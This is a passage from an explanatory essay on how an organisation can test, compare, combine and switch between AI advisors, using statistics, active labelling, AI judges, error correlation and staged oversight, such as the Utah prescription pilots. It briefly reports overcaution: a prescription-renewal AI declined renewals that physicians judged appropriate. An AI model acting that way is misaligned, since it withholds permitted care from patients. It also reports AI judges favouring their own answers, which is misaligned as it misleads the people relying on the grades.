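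The same calculation is easier to follow in units of local tasks. If 100 tasks give a standard error of 4 points, 16 tasks would give a standard error of 10 points, which equals the spread. The record therefore counts as much as 16 local tasks on which A led by 5 points, and B's combined lead is (100 × 6 − 16 × 5) / 116. The table shows the effect of changing the number of local tasks while B's local lead stays at 6 points.

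| Local tasks | Combined estimate | Probability that B is better | Average loss from choosing the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A by 0.8 points | 0.46 | 2.8 points |
| 14 | B by 0.1 points | 0.51 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | B by 3.3 points | 0.75 | 0.7 points |
| 100 | B by 4.5 points | 0.89 | 0.2 points |

With 10 tasks, A stays slightly ahead. The balance tips at 14, because 14 × 6 is just more than 16 × 5.

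The last column shows how much performance the company would lose, on average, because the favourite is sometimes the worse model. This helps the company decide whether to pay for more tests. Further testing could improve average performance by up to 2.8 points after 10 tasks, but by at most 0.2 points after 100. After 100 tasks, the company therefore has little reason to continue unless it also wants to know how good B is.

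A researcher would normally want far more than 100 tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of AI judges in medicine, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 119 paired observations would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A 6-point lead here is half that size, so detecting it as reliably would take roughly 470 tasks. But the company has to choose a model anyway, and it can act on a probability of 0.89 without waiting for statistical significance.

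The spread of 10 points is an assumption, which the company should check. It can collect scores for several pairs of similar models on tests from many fields, measure how much the gaps vary, and remove the part of that variation due to luck. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 11 points and a typical standard error of 4.5, the real spread is √(11² − 4.5²), or about 10. In this example, B stays ahead unless the spread is below 3.7 points, so the choice doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If the company noticed A because it topped a leaderboard, the record's 5 points may also need correcting for the winner's curse.

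### Why both models should get the same tasks

The standard error of 4 depends on both models having done the same tasks. Suppose both were right on 70 of them and both wrong on 14, while B alone was right on 11 and A alone on 5. Only the last 16 tasks affect the lead:

standard error = √(11 + 5 − (11 − 5)² / 100) / 100 = 0.04, or 4 points

If each model had received its own random set of 100 tasks, one model might have had an easier set. The standard error would rise to 5.8 points, the combined lead would fall to 3.2 points, and the probability that B is better would fall from 0.89 to 0.74. The company would need about 220 tasks per model to make up for this.

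### Labelling the cases where models disagree

A *label* is the correct answer to a task, or an expert's grade for a model's answer. If every answer in the example is either "replace" or "keep", the models disagree on exactly the 16 tasks that only one of them got right. An engineer could label only those 16. B would lead by 11 to 5, which is the same 6-point lead, with the same standard error, that labeling all 100 tasks would give.

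*Active selection* extends this idea to many models and to written answers that are never quite identical. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) describe a method that works as follows:

1. Every candidate answers every question in a pool, before anyone labels anything.
2. Each candidate starts with the same probability of being the best. A buyer with useful prior information, such as a public record, can start with unequal probabilities.
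3. For each question, the method measures how similar the candidates' answers are, giving most weight to pairs of candidates that are both still likely to be the best. It picks the question with the lowest weighted similarity.
4. An expert supplies the correct answer. Candidates whose answers are close to it become more probable, and the others less.
5. The method repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, then returns the most probable candidate.

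If three advisors have probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, the method prioritizes labelling a question where the two 45% advisors disagree over one where only the 10% advisor disagrees with the others.

Durmazkeser and colleagues simulated this on 23 datasets with known answers, using 156 models. To be sure of finding the best model, the method needed between 14.9% fewer labels (on Russian-to-English translation) and 81.8% fewer (on news summarization) than the strongest competing method.

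The method is less dependable early on, when a buyer with few labels would have to stop. On six of the datasets, a simpler rule that picks the questions with the least agreement did better for up to the first 16% of the labelling budget. Early mistakes can also be large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Durmazkeser and colleagues measured these mistakes at the point where their method found the best model in 70% of runs. In the worst 5% of runs, the chosen model scored at least 14.4% below the best one, compared with 2.4% when the same number of labels went to random questions.

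*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapts active selection to questions that arrive one at a time, as at a help desk. For each new question, the method treats each candidate's answer in turn as if it were correct and calculates how much the candidates' scores would then differ. The chance of requesting a label rises with that difference and with the uncertainty about which candidate is best. A labelled question that had a 10% chance of being labelled counts ten times, so that the method doesn't favour candidates that happen to do well on questions that divide the candidates.

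On ten datasets, this method saved up to 71.67% of the labels needed to find the best model. The savings were less consistent when any model within 2.5% of the best would do: it saved labels on five datasets, made no difference on three, and needed 20% more labels on a reading test and 28% more on calculus. Many buyers would accept a model that close to the best, so they can't count on the larger savings.

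Neither method shows whether the chosen model is good enough. In the earlier example, the 16 labels would be the same whether both models were right on 70 of the other tasks or on only 30. If all the advisors make the same mistake, such as ignoring the soil around a pipe, a method that looks for disagreement may never select that case for an engineer to label. Both methods also need reliable labels, and Durmazkeser and colleagues did not test their method with AI judges.

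### Borrowing a cheap model's answers

Testing can also be expensive because models cost money to run. A *bandit* method spends more of the budget on the models that look promising. In each round, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each model's average score so far, then runs the model with the highest total. A model can therefore be chosen because it has scored well or because it has rarely been tested.

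Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, improve the averages with help from a cheap model that can answer a very large pool of questions. The cheap model acts as a guide to how hard each question is:

corrected score = paid model's score − λ × (guide's score on the same questions − guide's score on the whole pool)

Suppose a paid model gets 80% on 50 questions. The guide gets 60% on those 50 and 50% on the whole pool, so the 50 were probably easier than the pool average. The method multiplies the guide's 10-point gap by λ and subtracts the result from the paid model's score. If λ is 0.5, the corrected score is 80 − 0.5 × 10, or 75%. The method sets λ from the data, and λ is close to zero when the guide's results barely correlate with the paid model's.

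The correction leaves this share of the original variance:

remaining variance = 1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results, n is the number of questions the paid model has answered, and N is the number of extra questions the guide has answered.

Ji and colleagues used the method to choose among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, with Llama 3.1 70B as the guide. The average ρ² was 0.1457, so even with an unlimited pool the correction would remove only about 15% of the variance, roughly the same effect as having 17% more questions. The accuracy lost while searching for the best model fell roughly in proportion.

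In a simulation where the guide was almost useless, with a ρ² of 0.002, the method did about as well as an ordinary bandit. An earlier form of the idea could increase the number of labels needed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports one case where a poor guide raised that number from 35 to 40, and another where too small a pool raised it from 652 to 869.

A guide's results can't replace tests of the paid models. They show which questions are hard, but they are the same whichever paid model is being tested, so they can't show which one is best. The method also requires grading the guide's answer to every question in the pool. Ji and colleagues could do this easily because MMLU-Pro comes with an answer key. The method would save the water company money on running models but not on engineers' time, which is probably the main cost.

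### Predicting a full score from a few questions

Researchers have also tried to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from a few of its questions. They use results from models already tested on the full benchmark to learn how scores on those few questions relate to the total, then apply that pattern to a new model. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 questions for each new model.

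When the new models were similar to the known ones, most methods worked well. The plain average of 50 random questions had a mean error of 4.8 points relative to the full score, while the best method had an error of 2.7. When the methods used patterns from the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%, the previously best method's error rose to 12.8 points. The plain average did as well as before, with an error of 4.6.

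More questions barely helped. With 200, the plain average was off by 2.0 points and the previously best method by 11.1. A pattern learned only from weak models can mislead because a strong model may succeed on different questions and score outside the range of scores in the method's data. Buyers are especially likely to have this problem because a newly released model is often better than all earlier ones.

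One method still helped a little with stronger models. It adjusts the plain average for how hard the sampled questions were for known models, much as Ji and colleagues do, and its average error was 4.0 points. Simply asking 100 random questions instead of 50 did better, with an error of 3.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that doubling a random sample beats every method even when the new models resemble the known ones, but their own average errors don't support this. In that case, the plain average of 100 questions was off by 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50.

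Predictions from one benchmark to another have been more reliable for new releases. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the possible scores missing. For 27 newly released models, it predicted each model's other scores from five known ones and data from before the model's release. The median error was 4.83 points, which is accurate enough for a rough estimate but about as large as the gap between A and B.

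All of these methods need other models' results on the same test. *BayesAME* (2026) can automatically determine how many questions a reliable estimate requires, but it too needs reference models' results on the full benchmark. A company that has just written its own test has no such results, so random tasks are the natural starting point.

A single random sample can still be unrepresentative. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compares ways of choosing questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Estimates from random samples of 10% of the questions differed from the full score by 3.5 points on average. The best method was off by 2.6 points, but three of the more elaborate methods did worse than random sampling. *HoloCosm* (2026) also finds that random samples do well on average but vary a lot from draw to draw. The company can reduce this risk by sampling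 separately from each pipe material and district, in proportion to their numbers.

### Ranking without correct answers

The company may not learn for ten years whether it was right to leave a pipe in the ground. Instead of waiting for real outcomes, it could have an AI predict where another model will make mistakes. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to rank domains by how well a given classifier would do in them. This tests whether predicted errors can stand in for real ones, although the buyer needs to rank several models in one domain.

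The results depended on how much the true accuracies differed. For detecting offensive tweets from 15 American cities, accuracy varied between cities with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best error predictor, Gemma 3 12B, ranked the cities with an average correlation of 0.635 with the true order. For judging the tone of Amazon reviews in 15 product categories, the standard deviation was 1.5 points. The best correlation was 0.392, and Gemma's was −0.015. Without labels, a company could not have known that Gemma would work well on tweets but be useless on reviews. Models with similar accuracy would also be hard to rank, because small errors in the predictions can reverse their order.

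A panel of AI judges can rank models well when the models differ widely in ability. *CoEval* (2026) ranked 13 models without using the correct answers, then compared the ranking with their true accuracy on science and reasoning questions. The Spearman correlation was 0.88 with a simple average of the judges' scores. It rose to 0.95 when the method gave more weight to questions that separated the models and to judges that agreed with the rest of the panel. But the models ranged from GPT-4o to a one-billion-parameter Llama, so few of them were close in ability.

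Giving more weight to judges that agree with one another helps exclude a careless judge. When the researchers added a judge that answered at random, the method gave it no weight. But judges can agree because they share a mistake, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that agreement among AI judges is not the same as agreement with people. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a method treats good and bad judges alike, more data can increase confidence in a wrong ranking.

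### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the average rank it got from the other seven.

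All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7. A company that used Sol as its only judge could easily have mistaken a middling candidate for one of the best.

Hiding the names didn't prevent this bias, and showing them reduced it by only 0.09 places. Removing the grading criteria made no clear difference either. The models may prefer their own style or their own idea of a good answer. Judges also tended to prefer longer answers, and a doubling in length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. The doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't yet show which judges come closest to expert opinion.

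Other studies disagree about how common the bias is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds it even when judges work from detailed criteria, and more of it when a judge recognizes its own work. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, while a third rated its own family more harshly than the other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, finds no strong preference for a judge's own family, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* finds no measurable preference in any of three families.

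Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It seems to score strictly overall, but less strictly when the answers are its own. Researchers who looked only at its raw scores would conclude that it was biased against its own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that simple comparisons can confuse favouritism with real differences in quality.

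The bias varies by judge and task, so a buyer can't assume that it is small. As a precaution, the buyer can choose a judge from a developer with no model among the candidates. This removes one source of bias but not the preference for long answers, and the judge may still know little about pipes.

An AI judge can still make the estimate from a few expert grades more precise. Suppose the judge grades both models' answers to 500 tasks without an answer key, and engineers grade the answers to a random 50 of those tasks. The company can then use the judge's grades to correct the engineers' result with Ji and colleagues' formula. If the judge's and the engineers' grades for the lead on each task have a correlation of 0.6, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.36 × 450/500, or about 68%. The 50 expert grades then give as precise an estimate as about 74 would alone. If the judge always favours B by the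 same amount, the bias cancels out, because it affects the 50 tasks and the 500 equally.

Some checks need no judge. Patel and colleagues describe a system that uses fixed rules to compare the steps an agent took with a plan written by people. Among 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those it accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct ones. The water company could use simple software to check whether an advisor opened all 400 leak histories or cited a pipe that doesn't exist.

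### Expert grades and quicker outcomes

Engineers can judge whether a recommendation follows from the records before anyone knows whether the pipe will burst. But their grades may favor advice that matches what they already do. If the company has always replaced its oldest pipes first, its engineers might mark down an advisor that correctly gives soil type more weight than age.

Testing the advisors on past records avoids both the wait and this bias. The company can give each advisor the records as they stood ten years ago, ask which pipes were most likely to burst, and compare the answers with what happened. If 4% of pipes burst each year, about a third would have burst at least once over the ten years, so there would be plenty of outcomes to check. The advisors must not see anything written later, including notes attached to old records. The company also can't know whether the pipes it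 replaced early on would have burst, and those were probably the ones that looked worst.

It could also ask about the near future, such as which pipes will burst in the next three months. The models could not have seen the answers, but only about ten bursts would occur among 1,000 pipes, so luck would have a large effect on the result. Predicting small leaks, which are more common, would give a clearer result sooner.

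The model that is best at predicting leaks this season may not be best at predicting bursts over ten years. The weighting formula can allow for this. Suppose B leads by 6 points on 100 quick questions, with a standard error of 4, and the difference between its leads on the quick and long-term questions has a standard deviation of 6 points. The variance of the local evidence rises from 16 to 16 + 36 = 52, so the 100 quick questions count for about as much as 31 direct ones. Combined with the record, they put B ahead by 2.2 points, and the probability that B is better falls from 0.89 to 0.65. The standard deviation of 6 points would have to be a guess at first, but past records could help estimate it.

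### A protocol for a local test

1. **Set the standard first.** Before seeing any answers, decide what score would be good enough and which mistakes would rule a candidate out, such as inventing a missing leak history.
2. **Draw tasks at random from real work.** Sample each pipe material and district in proportion, and keep the incomplete records and vague requests. Keep the tasks private, and set some aside unused for testing later models.
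3. **Run complete systems.** Give every candidate the same tasks in the software the staff will use, and repeat some tasks to see how much the answers vary.
4. **Change details that shouldn't matter.** Patel and colleagues suggest renaming equipment and shifting dates. If a recommendation changes when pipe 6 becomes pipe 12, the advisor is unreliable whatever its average score.
5. **Label the disagreements and some of the agreements.** With two candidates that disagree on 16 of 100 tasks, engineers could label those 16 and a random 30 of the other 84. The 46 labels give the same lead as 100 would, along with an estimate of each candidate's overall accuracy to within about 6 points (one standard error).
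6. **Grade blind.** Remove the names and shuffle the order of the answers. Have two engineers grade some of the same answers separately, to see how often they agree. If an AI judge helps, check it against the engineers on a random sample.
7. **Combine the result with the record.** Use the weighting formula, and stop testing when the average loss from choosing the favourite is worth less than the next batch of labels would cost.

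## When to switch, keep or combine models

The advisor that wins a local test may not stay the best choice. Its supplier may update it, a rival may overtake it, or the water company may finish replacing its cast-iron pipes and turn to plastic ones. The company therefore has to choose repeatedly, and each time it can switch to another advisor, keep the one it has or use several at once.

### Shifting weight between advisors

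Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this problem. In each round, a forecaster hears predictions from several experts, makes a prediction and then learns what happened. Suppose the water company asks its three advisors every month how likely it is that leaks in a certain district will exceed a set number. It gives each advisor a weight and uses the weighted average of their probabilities as its own forecast. At the end of the month, it updates the weights by the *multiplicative-weights rule*:

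new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

and rescales them to add up to 100%. The loss measures how bad the advisor's forecast was, and η sets how strongly the company reacts to it. A convenient loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the advisor gave to what actually happened. If η is 1, the rule then simply multiplies each weight by p, so an advisor that gave the outcome 90% keeps three times as much of its weight as one that gave it 30%.

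This rule can be slow to catch a change of leader. If A has been the best advisor for years, B's weight may be so small that B needs many good months to recover. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dealt with the case where the best expert changes from one stretch of time to the next. In their *fixed-share* method, every advisor gives up a small share of its weight after each update, and the other advisors divide it equally. With three advisors and a share of 10%,

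weight after sharing = 5% + 85% × weight before sharing

so no advisor ever falls below 5%.

The table starts after a long period in which A was best. B's supplier then improves B, and for three months B assigns 90% probability to the actual outcome while A and C assign it 30%. Under fixed share, in the first month A's weight becomes 90 × 0.3 = 27, B's becomes 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and C's becomes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Rescaling turns these into 81.8%, 13.6% and 4.5%, and the sharing step then produces the second row.

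| | Multiplicative weights: A, B, C (%) | Fixed share: A, B, C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 90.0, 5.0, 5.0 |
| After month 1 | 99.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 74.5, 16.6, 8.9 |
| After month 2 | 99.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 52.6, 36.8, 10.7 |
| After month 3 | 97.3, 2.6, 0.1 | 30.8, 59.0, 10.2 |

Fixed share puts B in the lead after three months. Without sharing, B would need seven such months to overtake A.

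The faster reaction makes the combined forecast less accurate when nothing changes. While A stays best, about 10% of the weight remains on weaker advisors. If A assigns a 90% probability to what happens and the other two each assign it 30%, the combined forecast assigns it only 84%.

### What the guarantees promise

*Fixed Share Forecaster* (Abernethy and Saint Croix, 2013) defines *regret* as the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note that with the loss used here, classical algorithms of this kind have a regret of at most ln N against N experts, however many rounds there are. For three advisors, that limit is about 1.1. If the weights start out equal, the probability that the combined forecast gives to the whole run of outcomes is the average of the three advisors' probabilities for it. That average is at least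 a third of the best advisor's probability, so after taking logarithms, the combined forecast's total loss is at most ln 3 more than the best advisor's.

Fixed share has a harder standard to meet, which is the best *sequence* of advisors, such as A for a year and then B. If there are N advisors, T rounds and k changes of leader, and each advisor gives up a share α, the extra loss is at most

ln N + k × ln((N − 1) / α) + (T − 1 − k) × ln(1 / (1 − α))

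For three advisors, 36 months, two changes and a share of 10%, the limit is 10.6, or about 0.29 a month. In the worst case, the combined forecast would typically give the actual outcome about 75% of the probability that the best sequence gave it. With 1,000 questions, the same two changes and a share of 0.2%, that figure rises to 98%. The guarantee is therefore far more useful to a company that can grade hundreds of answers than to one that grades a single answer a month. Herbster and Warmuth also found a version for losses that never exceed 1 per round, in which the extra loss depends on the number of changes, the number of experts and the best sequence's own loss, but not on the number of rounds.

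These limits hold for any series of outcomes, so the company doesn't have to assume that the future will resemble the past. But every advisor has to answer every question, and the company has to learn the result before the next round, which rules out forecasting bursts that take ten years to happen. The limits are also relative only to the advisors on hand, so if all three are bad at pipes, the combination will be bad too.

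The company has to give a new advisor a starting weight. Suppose it gives advisor D 10% and scales the others down by a tenth. If D turns out to be excellent, the combined forecast's loss from then on, without sharing, exceeds D's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. If D turns out to be useless, adding it increases the combined forecast's loss by at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. A strong public record would justify a larger starting weight.

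When D is an update of B, giving it all of B's weight is risky, because updates can introduce mistakes where the old version was right. A safer way to set D's weight quickly is to test it on the questions from earlier months and calculate the weight as if D had been there all along. This works only if D could not have seen the results.

### When a better model is not worth the move

Weights can move from one advisor to another for free, but a company's work can't. Someone has to retest the new model, rebuild the scaffold and instructions around it, and retrain staff who have learned where the old one goes wrong. A simple rule is to switch if

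expected gain per month × months until the next likely replacement > cost of retesting + rebuilding + retraining

Suppose the company expects a new model to give the right advice 4.5 percentage points more often than its current advisor. The advisor makes 200 recommendations a month, and each wrong one costs $300 in engineers' time. The gain is 0.045 × 200 × $300, or $2,700 a month. If a better model will probably replace the new one in five months, switching is worth $13,500. Retesting would cost $8,000, rebuilding $6,000 and retraining $10,000, a total of $24,000, so the company should keep the weaker model.

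The company should keep its current model even if it has already run the test. The $8,000 is spent either way, and the remaining $16,000 is still more than $13,500. The new model would have to be at least 5.3 points better to justify switching.

The next release might justify switching. If that model is another 4.5 points better, it beats the company's current one by 9 points, which is worth $27,000 over five months. The company pays the full cost each time it switches, so it does better with a few large upgrades than with many small ones.

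The expected gain is the easiest figure to get wrong. A company usually notices a new model because of a high score, and high scores tend to be partly luck. Pension funds and other institutions that fired managers for poor returns would have earned about the same returns if they had kept them. Delay also reduces the gain, since a switch that takes two months leaves only three months to benefit from it. The rule covers ordinary improvements, so it doesn't apply if the current advisor starts inventing leak histories or its supplier withdraws it.

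Some buyers avoid committing to one model. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US Office of Personnel Management, where more than 70% of staff already use language models, keeps access to four AI tools. This is only one agency, so we can't tell from it how common the practice is. Having a second tool ready makes it easier to switch and protects against an outage, but it improves the answers only if the tools make different mistakes.

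### What a second opinion is worth

In the earlier example of a local test, models A and B were both wrong on 14 of 100 pipes, while A alone was wrong on 11 and B alone on 5. B was therefore wrong on 19% of the pipes. The models agreed on 84 pipes, and B was wrong on 14 of those, or 17%, so A's agreement should barely raise the company's confidence in B's answers. If the two models' mistakes had been unrelated, B would have been wrong in only about 7% of the cases where they agreed.

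Disagreement between the models is more useful. An engineer who checked the 16 pipes where they disagreed could correct five of B's mistakes, while checking 16 pipes at random would catch about three.

Real models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

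Choosing a second model from another developer helps only a little. After adjusting for other similarities, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered more than sharing a developer. They estimated that when two models from different companies were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, they would agree about 74% of the time when both were wrong. A buyer who shortlists only excellent models should therefore expect them to share more of their remaining mistakes than average models would.

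The number of possible answers also affects how many shared failures go unnoticed. When the only options are "replace" and "keep", two models that are both wrong always agree. If the advisors could also recommend relining or monitoring a pipe, and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of their shared failures, about 8 of the 14 would go unnoticed and 6 would show up as disagreements.

Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. In some cases the models agreed because the question or the official answer was flawed. Kim and colleagues' figures could be somewhat too high for the same reason.

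*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) suggests that polling many models doesn't solve the problem of which one to trust. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors and concludes that improvement requires better models or better reference material. But an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one. Multiplicative weights could fix this second problem by shifting weight towards the best model as someone grades the answers, which should bring the combination close to 90.5%. Reaching 98.4% would require knowing which model to trust on each question, and a single weight per model can't provide that.

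Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer has an AI rank the applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, fewer than 1% would have missed out. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. Still, if one AI advisor wrongly passes over a pipe, several others may well do the same. A leak sensor or an engineer who knows the street may be more likely to catch the problem than another language model, because their information comes from a different source.

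### Widening authority in stages

People can provide that independent check at first and then do less of it as evidence builds up. A pilot that began in Utah in autumn 2026 works this way. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it can't treat severe acne. Its authority grows in three stages:

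1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The state's account differs on several details. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Later reviews are weekly and then monthly, and the monthly samples cover at least 10% of cases. To advance, a system must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped a prescription. After a severe adverse event, physicians go back to approving every prescription.

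The number of cases matters as much as the threshold. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% on 100 cases, but less than a 2% chance on 400. The state's "hundreds of cases" is therefore a much stricter requirement than the first stage's 100 patients would be.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why a system with a good record should still go through the first stage. The pilot uses Doctronic's system to renew existing prescriptions. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that the system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the pilot's first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and the physicians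 agreed with 69% of those decisions. Overall, they agreed with the system in about 85% of cases.

Matching a treatment plan and renewing a prescription are different tasks, so the drop from 99% doesn't prove that the original claim was wrong. Most of the disagreement over declined renewals was the safer kind, in which physicians thought the system had been too cautious. When a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, the share of renewals that at least one of them considered appropriate rose from 91% to 97%. So whether a system passes a 95% threshold can depend on how many physicians review each case and how the state counts their disagreements.

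All of these data came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident but that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months, a physician still had to approve every prescription.

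The state originally required 250 prescriptions in total before Doctronic's system could move to the second stage, where it has more freedom. It now requires 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another. The water company could do the same with pipe materials, and let its advisor act alone on cast iron while engineers still approve every decision about plastic. A new model should start again at the first stage, so the decision to switch should take into account the engineers' extra checking.

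Utah's office is also less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that principle, the water company should let its advisor order inspections long before letting it order a pipe removed.

### What official guidance asks of buyers

The US government has turned several of these precautions into rules for its own agencies. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to test the systems on offer before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must also let agencies keep testing regularly, for example every three or six months. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. That data should resemble what the system will encounter in use, and the vendor should not have access to it.

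The memo is less strict about updates. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also consider asking for notice before a vendor adds new features and, where practicable, decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. These measures matter when models change every few months, because an agency that tests quarterly could use a new version for up to three months before testing it.

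A newer contract clause requires contractors to notify the US government of some model changes. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued the clause in autumn 2026. Contractors must report, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, increases bias, or reduces its accuracy or performance. The government may run its own automated assessments and suspend use of the model at any time.

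The duty to give notice covers only changes for the worse. In the earlier example, the new version of the water company's system was more accurate, but the engineers made worse decisions with it. A supplier could reasonably regard that update as an improvement and give no notice. The water company would do better to ask for notice of every new version and continued access to the old one, so that it can test both on the same private tasks before its engineers rely on the replacement.
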